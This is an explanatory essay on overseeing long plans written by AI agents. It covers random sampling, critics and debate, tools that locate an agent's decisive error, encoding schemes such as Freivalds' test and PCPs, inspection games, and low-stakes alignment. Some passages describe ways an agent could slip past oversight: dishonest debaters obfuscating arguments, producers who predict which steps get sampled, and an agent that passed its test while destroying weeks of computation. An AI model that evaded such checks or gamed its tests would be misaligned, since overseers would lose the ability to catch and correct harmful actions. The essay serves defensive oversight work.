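A plan can be disastrous even when every step is right by itself. Suppose step 140 copies a million customers' records to a test server, and step 330 gives an outside contractor access to that server. A careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with either step alone, since it is fine for a contractor to use a test server that holds only invented data, but together the steps give the contractor the customers' details.

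Sampling is especially weak against flaws that show only when two steps are read together. A random sample of 200 steps out of 1,000 includes both steps only 4% of the time, and even then the reviewer might read them a day apart. Checking every pair is impractical, since 1,000 steps make 499,500 pairs. At five minutes each, they would take a full-time reviewer about 20 years.

The flaw can also be an omission. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,243 failed runs by AI agents that answer questions by searching the web. In 22.8% of them, the main error was that the agent never looked at evidence it needed.

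The approver can catch some of these by checking properties of the whole plan instead of its steps:

- *Irreversible actions.* She lists every action that nobody could undo. Next to each, she writes what has to be true before it happens and which step makes sure of it. For step 612, the condition is that the copy is complete. When she looks for the step that confirms this, she finds none before step 612.
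- *Total effect.* She adds up what the plan does: how many records it deletes, how many people gain access, how much it spends. Forty steps that each delete 1% of the records may all look modest, but the total is 40%.
- *The end state.* She runs the plan on a copy of the database and compares the result with what the company asked for. This can expose an omission, because a table that no step copies will be missing at the end.
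- *Who can reach what.* She writes down where the customer records are after each major stage and who has access to each place. This would expose the problem with the test server.

If the plan has ten irreversible actions and each takes 15 minutes to trace, the first of these checks takes two and a half hours. Besides limiting what each step can change, the database could prevent total deletions from exceeding the number of records it has confirmed as copied. This limit still holds if the agent departs from the plan, unlike a total that she adds up. It corresponds to the fail-safe operation that military suppliers need for critical characteristics.

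### Making a critic name the worst step

The approver can also delegate the search. In *directed search*, a critic, either a person or an AI system, reads the whole plan and names the step most likely to ruin it, and the approver checks only that step. If the plan has one critical flaw and the critic names it with probability q, this check is as likely to catch the flaw as checking a random fraction q of the plan. For a 1,000-step plan, a critic who is right a quarter of the time gives the approver the same chance of catching the flaw as 250 random checks, and the approver spends only five minutes.

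Having a critic search for flaws works because recognising a flaw is often much easier than finding it. The approver might read past step 612 without seeing anything wrong. If the critic says that step 612 deletes the old database and that no earlier step compares the row counts, she can confirm both in a few minutes.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based a proposal for supervising AI on this asymmetry in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns making short statements on opposite sides of a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

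For a long plan, the debate can narrow the dispute to a single step. If the plan has 1,000 steps, the system defending it gives the state the database should be in after step 500, and the critic indicates whether the plan first goes wrong before or after that point. They repeat this at the middle of the disputed half until only one step is left, which takes about ten rounds, and the approver judges that step. Doubling the length of the plan adds only one round.

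Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. A simple program acted as judge and had to recognise each digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The task was tiny, but the judge saw six pixels in both cases, so the results compare random checks with directed ones.

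Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the AI debaters had the text. The judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. But in every debate, one side had the right answer and could quote from the story. A critic of an unfamiliar plan may not have those advantages.

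In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano raised the hardest objection to debate, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible pieces without knowing which one is wrong. The honest opponent can tell that the conclusion is false, but not which piece is wrong. Similarly, a critic who is sure that the plan has a flaw but can't find it has to guess. If it picks one of 1,000 steps at random, it has a 0.1% chance of naming the flawed one, so the approver will nearly always look at a good step and conclude that the critic was mistaken.

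Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so it can express doubt without locating the error. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes the argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion.

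A plan that fails if any step fails is about as unstable as an argument can be. A plan with 1,000 steps is certain to work if every step is certain to be right, but its chance of working drops to 37% if each step is independently 99.9% likely to be right. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case that worries the approver most, unless someone rebuilds the plan so that it still works when one step fails.

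*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate for an AI agent that does research. One of its four main claims is that the agent works in a setting that tolerates some errors. Research often does, because somebody can repeat an experiment, but a task where one error could delete the only copy of the customer records does not.

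A fluent defender may also talk the approver out of a real flaw. A critic built on the same model as the planner may share its misunderstanding, in which case its finding no flaw is weak evidence that the plan has none. The critic must also name something even when the plan is fine, so the approver will often check a harmless step. She can limit the damage by requiring evidence. Qi and colleagues' tool discards a suspected error unless it can quote both the wrong statement and the instruction or result it contradicts. When they removed this stage, the tool's average accuracy on their two new datasets fell from 38.6% to 33.6%.

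### How well AI tools find the decisive error

A critic's usefulness depends on q, and three studies from 2026 measure something close to q. Each looks for the *decisive error* in an agent's run, roughly the earliest step whose correction could have turned failure into success.

Qi and colleagues had annotators find this step in 486 failed runs, 400 on customer-service tasks and 86 on long coding tasks. Their tool lists suspected errors, removes those the agent later repaired, and asks an AI model to choose among the rest. Across seven datasets, it identified the exact step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.3% for the best model that simply read the run and answered.

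Liang and colleagues' tool audits each run in three ways. One audit reads the whole run, another works backwards from the parts of the question that the answer fails to satisfy, and a third goes forward step by step. A further call to the same AI model then weighs the three reports against the record of the run. In a test on 300 runs, the tool found the exact faulty step 49% of the time, compared with 46% for three copies of the same general audit and 44% when a vote replaced the final judgment. An approver who can run three critics should therefore give them different instructions and check what they cite instead of counting their votes.

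In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch a run as it unfolds and raise an alarm at the decisive error. Of the three tests, only theirs includes successful runs.

| Study | Runs tested | Average length | Exact step found | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 400 customer-service runs | 29 steps | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | 86 coding runs | 120 steps | 24.4% | 17.4% |
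| Liang and colleagues | 1,243 web-search runs | 73 messages | 44.9% | 39.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15% of about 2,300 runs, held back from training | not given | 59.5% of failed runs | 54.0% |

Even the weakest of these results is far better than chance, since a random guess in a 120-step run would be right less than 1% of the time. If 24.4% accuracy held on a 1,000-step plan, checking the named step would be as likely to find the flaw as checking 244 random steps, but accuracy would probably be lower on a plan that long. The accuracy of models that simply read the run fell from between 35% and 50% on the shortest runs to below 15% on the longest. Qi and colleagues' tool did better on the longest runs, at just over 20%, but no group of runs came close to 1,000 steps.

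The figures also overstate how well the tools work. Qi's and Liang's tools are given runs already known to have failed, whereas the approver wants to find out whether her plan will fail. Both teams kept only runs in which annotators could identify the decisive error. In Liang and colleagues' data, an AI model first suggested where to look and a single annotator then settled each case, which may favour tools that make judgements similar to that model's. Zhang and colleagues inserted the errors that caused some of their failures and used AI judges to locate the errors in the rest.

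False alarms matter most when bad runs are rare. Zhang and colleagues' small model raised an alarm in 2.4% of the sound runs, compared with 43.2% for its strongest competitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Suppose five runs in 100 contain a decisive error. Both models would point to the right step in about three of them, but the small model would raise about two false alarms and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 41. A reviewer is likely to stop reading alarms carefully after a few dozen false ones. The small model's advantage could shrink on runs unlike those it was trained on.

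A critic may also name a real flaw that isn't the critical one. Qi and colleagues closely examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. When a plan hasn't run yet, the approver can't look back to see which error was decisive, so they should ask the critic which step is wrong, what would go wrong as a result, and whether anyone could undo it.

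These tools define failure as not completing the task, and none of them looks for harm. They would count the agent in Rahman and colleagues' study as a success because it passed its test, even though it destroyed weeks of computation. A critic for the database plan should instead be told to look for steps that could lose, expose or corrupt records, even if the migration finishes on time.

With those instructions, a critic can find some of the flaws that the labels miss. Suppose the labels capture only half of critical flaws, and a critic names 20 further steps that have a 25% chance of including any given critical flaw outside the labelled steps. The approver reads the 80 labelled steps and the 20 named ones, then randomly samples 100 of the remaining 900. If she recognises every flaw she looks at, she has a 67% chance of catching a lone critical flaw, compared with 57% if she used the labels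 without the critic. If she chose all 200 steps at random, her chance would be 20%.

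## Encoding work so that one flaw shows in many places

A critic helps the approver only if it finds the flaw. In a few kinds of work, nobody has to find the flaw itself, because somebody can first rewrite the work so that any one flaw spoils a large share of the things a checker might examine. A few random checks will then probably hit the damage. A sample of 100 steps usually misses the flaw in step 612 because it spoils only one step in 1,000. If it spoiled 500 of them, ten random checks would miss it less than one time in 1,000.

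### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives a third. If A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a computer reports that the product is C, and one of C's million entries is wrong. A checker who recalculates 100 entries at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the error.

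Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much better check in 1977, which the University of Washington's *CSE525* lecture notes describe as one of the first uses of randomization in algorithms. It works like this:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives a list of 1,000 numbers, and multiply A by that list.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two resulting lists. If C is the true product, they are identical, so any difference proves that C is wrong.

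Multiplying a table by a list takes a million multiplications, so one round takes three million.

Suppose the only wrong entry in C is in row 7 and column 250, and is too large by 5. The seventh number in the list from step 3 is then too large by 5 if coin 250 came up one, and correct if it came up zero, so the test detects the error half the time. If C has several errors, they might cancel out, but the chance of detecting them is still at least one half. To see why, suppose a row has at least one error and the coin for that error's column is tossed last. The row's total error differs between the two outcomes of that toss, so it can be zero for at most one of them.

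If the check is run for 20 rounds with new coin flips each time, the probability that every round misses the error is at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to recompute the product. Recomputing random entries with the same number of multiplications would cover 60,000 of them and have a 6% chance of finding the error.

The test works because at least half of the possible lists r reveal a wrong entry. Mascagni, Ji and Li recommend this kind of check for very large matrices and for computers prone to soft errors, which are faults that change a stored number without stopping the machine. Their variant draws the numbers in r from a bell curve instead of tossing coins.

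Lecture notes from the University of Illinois apply the same idea to a simpler problem, checking whether two lists are equal. The company could use it after the copying steps, when the old and new databases should contain the same million account balances. A program tosses a coin for each customer, adds up the balances of the chosen half in each database, and compares the two totals. The chances of noticing an error are:

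| Error in the copied balances | Compare 100 random balances | Compare one grand total | Compare 20 random-half totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong balance | 0.01% | 100% | over 99.9999% |
| Two wrong balances that cancel out | 0.02% | 0% | over 99.9999% |
| One balance already wrong in the old database and copied faithfully | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a program can read both databases quickly, it may as well compare every balance. Comparing totals is useful when the databases are far apart, because the program doesn't have to move a million records. Either method could provide the confirmation that the plan lacks before step 612.

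### Storing a file so that small losses do no harm

Errors in matrix products spread without any preparation, but errors in most other work don't. For stored data, engineers make errors spread by using an *erasure code*, which lengthens the data so that part of it is enough to rebuild the whole. For example, an engineer storing the numbers 3 and 5 can treat them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, and also store the heights at positions 3 and 4, which are 7 and 9. Any two of the four numbers determine the line, which gives back the 3 and 5.

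Longer data needs a curve instead of a line. To store 1,000 numbers, an engineer fits a polynomial curve through them and stores 2,000 points on it, any 1,000 of which are enough to rebuild the curve. This is a *Reed–Solomon code*. None of the original numbers is permanently lost unless at least 1,001 of the 2,000 points are missing. If that many are missing, a checker who asks for ten points at random will fail to notice less than one time in 1,000.

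Juels and Kaliski (2013), in *PORs*, use such codes in a method they first published in 2007. A client sends a file to a storage company, deletes her own copy, and wants regular evidence that she could get the file back, without downloading it each time. Juels and Kaliski call this evidence a *proof of retrievability*. In their example, a 2-gigabyte file is divided into about 134 million blocks. If the company loses one block of the unencoded file, a check of 1,000 random blocks has about a 1 in 134,000 chance of detecting the loss.

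So the client prepares the file before she sends it:

1. She cuts it into chunks of 223 blocks and adds 32 redundant blocks to each. She can then repair a chunk with up to 16 damaged blocks, even if she doesn't know which ones they are.
2. She encrypts every block.
3. She adds a million *sentinels*, blocks with random contents that look just like the encrypted ones.
4. She shuffles all the blocks into a secret order.

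For each check, she names the positions of 1,000 sentinels and the company sends back what it has stored there. Without the shuffling, the company could ruin the file by deleting 17 blocks of one chunk, and it would hardly ever delete a sentinel.

The prepared file is about 15% larger than the original. If the company damages 0.5% of its blocks, each chunk has an average of 1.3 damaged blocks, and the chance that any of the 600,000 chunks has more than 16 is less than 1 in 200,000. To make the loss of the file likely, the company would have to do more damage, which is easier to detect. Even at 0.5%, each check has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting the damage, and the chance that 12 checks in a row miss it is less than one in a million. The 71.3% allows for a company that still returns some damaged blocks correctly. If the blocks were gone, one check would detect the loss 99.3% of the time.

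The random checks would still miss a single lost block, but this does no harm because the client can repair it. The approver can't repair step 612 this way, so missing a flaw there could do harm.

Juels and Kaliski assume that the company treats a check the same way as a real request for the file. A company that doesn't could pass every check and then refuse to return the file. The method also suits only files that don't change. If the client edits a few blocks, the company learns that those blocks aren't sentinels and can damage them without much risk.

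### Data availability sampling on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, keep in agreement. Services called rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the data on Ethereum in packets called *blobs*. Before the nodes accept a new block, they must confirm that its proposer has published the blobs, because nobody can check transactions whose data is missing. Originally, every node downloaded every blob. Ryan, Feist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *EIP-7594* that each node download only a sample.

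*Revisiting Secure DAS in One and Two Dimensions* explains the PeerDAS design, which divides each blob into 64 cells and extends them to 128 with a Reed–Solomon code. The extended blobs form the rows of a grid with 128 columns, and any 64 columns are enough to rebuild all the blobs. A proposer who wants to keep any of the data secret therefore has to withhold at least 65 columns.

According to Consensys' *PeerDAS* documentation, an ordinary full node stores four columns and samples another four. Nodes that also vote on blocks must keep at least eight. If the proposer withholds 65 columns, a node that requests eight at random will receive all eight 0.27% of the time. Without the code, the proposer could withhold one column out of 64, and eight random requests would miss it 87.5% of the time.

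The proposer may also know which columns each node will ask for, and could publish just enough of them to deceive a chosen few nodes. By Benedikt and Francesco's formula for this worst case, the chance of deceiving 2% or more of 10,000 nodes is below one in a billion if each node samples eight columns.

This works only if the proposer encoded the data correctly. If he filled the extra columns with junk, nodes might not be able to rebuild anything from 64 columns. To prevent this, he publishes a short cryptographic *commitment* to each blob, which ties him to one correctly extended version, and the nodes check every cell against it.

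Ethereum's developers switched on PeerDAS with the Fusaka upgrade on 3 December 2025. Under the schedule in the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 7* (2025), the maximum rose from 9 blobs per block to 15 on 9 December and 21 on 7 January 2026. Fusaka was still the latest major upgrade in late November 2026, when The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the next one had no date for the main network.

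The nodes' samples show that the proposer published the data. They don't show that the transactions in it are valid, or that nodes keep storing their columns for the required 18 days or so. The monitoring tool in ethPandaOps' *Announcing Live Custody Monitoring for PeerDAS* tests storage separately by requesting columns that nodes advertise holding.

### The PCP theorem

Erasure codes protect data against loss. The *PCP theorem*, short for probabilistically checkable proofs, shows that a similar rewriting can protect a conclusion against faulty reasoning. Normally a checker has to read a whole proof, since one bad line can make it worthless. Arora, Lund and colleagues, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, proved that the right format removes the need. The theorem covers every claim in the class NP, which contains the claims that have a reasonably short proof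 a computer can check in reasonable time. For each of them there is a checking procedure with these properties:

- If the claim is true, somebody can write a proof that the checker always accepts.
- If the claim is false, the checker rejects any supposed proof with probability at least one half.
- The checker reads a constant number of bits of the proof, however long it is, and picks their positions at random.

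The University of Washington's *CSE 533* notes give 100 as a possible value for the constant number of bits read per round, and Harsha's *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs* (2004) states that three are enough. At 100 bits a round, a checker reads 2,000 bits in 20 rounds and accepts a false claim less than one time in a million, whether the proof has a million bits or a billion.

The original construction uses the same type of curve as the Reed–Solomon code. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves, each drawn through 1,000 numbers, agree at no more than 999 points. Changing one of the 1,000 numbers therefore changes at least 1,001 of the 2,000 stored points. Someone with a false claim can cheat by submitting text that isn't a proper encoding or by properly encoding a proof with a bad line in it. The format includes extra material that makes both kinds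 of cheating show up in a large share of the possible checks.

The prover can only do this rewriting if he has a complete proof, with every line in a form that a machine could check. The checker needs the claim in exact formal language and has to read all of it. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, and Harsha's thesis is about how much longer. The prover also has to commit to the whole text before the checker chooses where to look. Otherwise he could make up each answer to suit the question.

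The guarantee covers the claim, not each line of the proof. If the claim is true, the checker will probably accept a rewritten proof that contains a few wrong bits.

### Whether a written plan can be encoded

If the approver applied an erasure code to the text of her 1,000-step plan, she could recover every word after a disk failure, including the mistaken instruction in step 612 to delete the old database. The code protects only against damage that happens after the encoding, and step 612 was already wrong by then.

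To encode the plan's correctness instead, she would need a formal statement of what a correct plan is. She can write parts of one. For example, every record in the old database must appear in the new one with the same contents, and no step may delete a table before an earlier step has compared it with its copy. But once a rule is that exact, a program can usually check all 1,000 steps against it in seconds, so she has no reason to encode the plan. Encoding is useful when a full check would take too long, as with a huge computation, or when the checker can't access all the data.

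Much of what she cares about is hard to define exactly, such as which contractors deserve access to customer records or what counts as an acceptable interruption to the business. If she asks somebody to translate these requirements into formal language, the translation can contain mistakes, and random checks of the proof would not reveal them.

Encoding the work also does not expose a false assumption in the goal or the plan. Suppose the company tells the agent that nobody uses the old reporting tables, when the finance team needs them every quarter. Or suppose the plan assumes that no customer will change an address while the copying runs. A formal proof would start from the same assumption, and since the reasoning after that point is sound, every random check would pass.

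Ordinary prose also doesn't spread an error across many checks the way Freivalds' test does. One wrong entry in a matrix product makes half of the test's possible checks fail. But if the agent moves the deletion from a safe place in the plan to step 612, the other steps can read exactly as before.

### Bookkeeping, second derivations and matching totals

People have long built a weaker kind of redundancy into ordinary work. In *double-entry bookkeeping*, a clerk records each transaction twice. A $540 payment for supplies appears once as money leaving the bank account and once as an addition to supplies. If the clerk writes $450 on one side, the year's two column totals differ by $90, so a single comparison reveals the error however many entries there are. But the totals still match if the clerk writes $450 on both sides, picks the wrong account, or forgets the payment, so auditors have to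 look for these errors in other ways.

Comparing totals can also show where an error is. Suppose the company makes a table of its copied customers, counted by region and by the year they joined. One wrong count makes one region's total and one year's total wrong, and the error is in the cell for that region and year.

The approver can also calculate a figure in two ways and compare the results. Suppose the agent's estimates for the 800 copying steps add up to two hours. She knows that the old database holds 1.8 terabytes and that the connection carries 100 megabytes per second, so the copying should take five hours. Without reading any of the 800 steps, she now knows that something is wrong in them, perhaps that the plan leaves out the largest tables. She can then compare the two figures for half of the tables and keep halving, as in debate, to find the step responsible in about ten rounds.

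A rough estimate of copying time won't reveal a missing table of 1,000 customers, because the time would hardly change. Comparing exact counts is better, but the counts need to come from separate sources. If both come from the old database's own list of tables, a table missing from that list will be missing from both counts. A customer count from the billing system would be a better comparison.

She can ask the agent to list what each step needs and produces. Suppose step 30 should create a table that 40 later steps fill, but the agent left that out. Those 40 steps then need a table that no earlier step produces. A random sample of 100 steps would almost certainly include at least one of them, and a program comparing the lists would find them all.

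This works for step 612 only if the step's list of needs includes a confirmed copy. The agent may leave that out for the same reason it may fail to label the step as critical, so the program should add the requirement to every deletion step.

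## Random checks as deterrent and as training signal

People may work differently when they know that someone will check their work, but most of the calculations so far treat flaws as accidents that the review only measures. Suppose a contractor, rather than an agent, writes the 1,000-step plan. He is supposed to open the files and confirm the details of every step, and he saves ten minutes each time he skips this. He knows that the approver will read 100 steps but not which ones.

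### When a shortcut stops paying

Let G be what the contractor gains from a shortcut, q the chance that the approver catches it, and F the penalty if she does, on top of losing the gain. On average the shortcut earns him

(1 − q) × G − q × F

This is negative when q is greater than G / (G + F). With q at 10%, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain, so he must expect to lose over 90 minutes' pay if he is caught saving ten minutes. If the approver recognises only 80% of the shortcuts she reads, q falls to 8% and the penalty has to be more than 11.5 times the gain.

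Taking many shortcuts is easier to deter than taking one. If he skips his checks on 40 steps, she has a 98.6% chance of catching at least one. If he then has to redo all 40, an added penalty worth about half of what one shortcut saves him makes the scheme unprofitable. A penalty large enough to deter a single shortcut therefore deters larger schemes too.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. If the state would gain ten times as much from an undetected violation as it would lose through sanctions, it will comply only if the inspectors' chance of catching it is above 10/11, or about 91%. Inspectors have to come closer to checking everything as the violation becomes more valuable.

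### Why the inspector should randomise

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break the rules. Avenhaus illustrates it with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors check every passenger, everyone pays and the checks bring in no fines. If they check nobody, nobody needs to pay, so checking becomes worthwhile again. Neither policy is stable, so in equilibrium the inspector checks at random.

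Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60, and checking one passenger costs €1.50. Paying and dodging cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5%. Checks break even for the inspector when 1.50/60, or 2.5%, of passengers travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both percentages.

In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, even though they checked tickets about as often as the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

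In the model, some cheating remains because an inspector who never found any would stop checking. The inspector can prevent this cheating by announcing a rate of checks and credibly committing to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. If passengers believe that inspectors will check slightly more than 5% of them whatever happens, they do best to pay every time. The approver should tell the contractor her sampling rate and keep to it even after a long run of clean samples. If she wants to check less after a good record, she should publish that rule in advance.

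The timing of inspections matters when the person being inspected can see them happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a model by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a few visits over many periods. Suppose an inspector can visit a site once in ten days, and the contractor there wants to cheat once. He gains G if he succeeds and loses G if the inspector comes that day. If the inspector is equally likely to come on any of the ten days, the contractor can wait for the visit and cheat afterwards, which works nine times out of ten.

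By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit with probability 1/11 on each of the first nine days and 2/11 on the last. This lowers the contractor's expected gain from 90% of G to 82%. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to the schedule can make the other side comply while visits remain but not after the last one, so it is useful to hold visits back.

The inspector could also decide at random each morning whether to visit, with a 10% chance of going. This still averages one visit per ten days, and it cuts the contractor's expected gain to 80% of G, because he never knows that the visits are over. But about a third of ten-day periods would have no visit. An approver who reviews an agent's work as it proceeds can use the same method by deciding at random, separately for each step, whether to check it.

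### Experiments with roads and taxes

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of an audit on 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose groups of neighbouring villages, 283 villages in all, and told them before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

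To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes at random places in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. In villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. The estimated reduction ranges from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the method and the items included, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance.

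The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Villages that had an audit during construction did about the same as those whose only audit came after the engineers had finished measuring. The audits cost $335 per village and reduced the missing money by about $468.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and weren't enough to prosecute anyone. The chance of a penalty was therefore much lower than the chance of an audit. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%, probably because he had more to lose from exposure.

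Some of the corruption may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road. Olken thinks this was probably favouritism but can't rule out that the officials trusted their relatives to work harder.

Olken compared a guaranteed audit with a rare one, so the experiment can't show how well a partial sample deters. He speculates that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit. He also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing spending, but only where there was no audit. People may watch less closely when they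 know an official will check.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both groups. Both the audits and the letters made people report more of the income that only they could declare. Neither changed their reporting of income that employers and banks had already declared, because almost nobody was hiding any of it.

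The Danish result suggests that random checks deter more when the approver has only the contractor's word for what he did. If he says he compared the row counts, and the database keeps its own log of comparisons, a program can match the two, so he has little reason to lie even without random checks.

### How many items a cheat must falsify

Inspectors of nuclear material have to assume that a dishonest operator chooses where to hide a theft. They start from the amount of material that would do harm and work out how many items the operator would have to falsify to obtain it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

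Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed cans with a kilogram of plutonium each. To steal 8 kilograms, the operator has to empty at least eight cans and fill them with something else. The detection formula then gives the number of cans the inspector must check. It doesn't matter which eight cans the operator picks, because the inspector draws at random. The calculation changes with the size of the cans:

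| Plutonium in each can | Cans the operator must empty | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 80 | 36 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 312 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 527 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 777 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 950 |

When one can holds enough for a bomb, the inspector is no better off than the approver looking for step 612.

The operator could also take 8 grams from each of the 1,000 one-kilogram cans. Every can would then be short, but by less than 1%, which a rough scale would miss. So the inspector needs a quick test on many cans to find empty ones, and a precise measurement on a few to find small shortages.

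The same reasoning applies to a contractor who wants to steal customer records. Suppose the harm becomes serious at 40,000 records, and the database refuses any step that exports more than 5,000. He then needs at least eight dishonest steps instead of one, and 312 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Random checks should be more frequent for items that are more tempting to cheat on. Avenhaus reports that in arms control models, the inspector should put more effort where a violation would be most profitable, and that violations concentrate there too.

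### Drawing the sample after the work is fixed

These guarantees fail if the producer can predict the sample. Suppose the contractor learns which 100 steps the approver will read. He does those properly and skips his checks on the rest, so 5% of the remaining steps are wrong. She finds no flaws and reports with 95% confidence that the plan has at most 28 flawed steps, when it has 45.

Partial knowledge helps him too. If she always reads the first 50 steps and draws the other 50 at random, a single dishonest step placed later in the plan has a 5.3% chance of being in her sample, about half the 10% chance it would have if she drew all 100 at random. She can avoid this by working in a fixed order:

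1. The contractor hands over the finished plan, and she saves a copy he can't change.
2. She draws the step numbers with a random number generator whose output nobody could have known earlier.
3. She checks the saved copy, including any files or test results the steps refer to.
4. If he changes the plan afterwards, she treats the changed steps as new work and draws again.

Olken used a similar safeguard for his measurements. He told the villages about the audits in advance, but they didn't learn of the engineers' survey until the engineers arrived. An official who knew where the engineers would dig could have put the missing gravel there.

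The contractor can know the sampling rate, since it is what deters him, but not which steps will be checked. The approver should also keep that selection from anyone who could pass it on, and avoid choosing "random" steps in her head, because the contractor may learn her habits.

### Retraining on a sample of decisions

Checks on an AI agent can also provide data for *training*, which adjusts a model so that it is more likely to produce outputs that scored well. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) describes *low-stakes* situations, in which this is enough to keep mistakes under control. In these situations, no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

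Christiano measures this with three numbers. Let ρ (rho) be the most that a single decision can cost compared with a better one, k the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of an earlier one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-intentioned system of similar ability, to be at most some constant times

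ρ × k × √T

If T grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the shortfall per decision falls to a tenth.

The argument goes as follows:

1. For each decision, imagine that the well-intentioned system takes over immediately afterwards. The cost of the decision is how much worse things then turn out than if that system had made this decision too.
2. Adding up these costs over all decisions gives the whole shortfall.
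3. Training on a score that estimates the costs pushes them down. For simple models, mathematicians have proved that the total then grows no faster than √T.

Christiano acknowledges that this proof doesn't cover neural networks, but argues informally that a similar bound should hold for them. The argument also depends on having a good score, and he wants to isolate the problem of finding one.

Christiano describes training on all the data, but the argument requires only a score that is right on average. A reviewer who checks a random 10% of decisions can provide such a score if the training counts each checked decision ten times. The extra noise weakens the bound for simple models by a factor of √10, or about three. If she instead picks the decisions that are easiest to judge, the score is no longer right on average and the argument fails.

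Suppose an agent that updates customer records has a habit that spoils 1% of its steps, and each spoiled step takes ten minutes to repair. A reviewer checks 10% of steps at random. When she finds a spoiled step, the developers retrain the agent, which removes the habit after another 1,000 steps. On average, the habit spoils ten steps up to and including the one she catches, and ten more during the retraining. Repairing them takes about 200 minutes, even if the agent goes on to take ten million steps. If she checked only 1% of steps, the repairs would take about 18 hours.

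Random checks can train out a bad habit only if the reviewer recognises the steps it spoils. If she never does, the habit stays, and if the habit makes the work look better to her, training on her scores may strengthen it.

### Why one catastrophic act escapes

Now suppose the habit is deleting databases before anyone has confirmed the copy. The first time it appears, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer doesn't check that step. If she does check it, she finds the flaw after the agent has deleted the customer records. Retraining might prevent the next deletion, but the company has lost its data. She can prevent the loss only by reading the step before it runs.

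In Christiano's terms, ρ is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee. He notes that the bound is meaningful only when ρ × k, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. He divides AI safety into a low-stakes problem and a catastrophe problem, and starts with the low-stakes one because he knows how to define it.

One objection is that this leaves out what people fear most, an AI doing something sudden and irreversible. Christiano replies that a low-stakes world could still be dangerous. Even if every large change had to happen in thousands of small pieces, people who didn't understand the pieces could let things go badly wrong.

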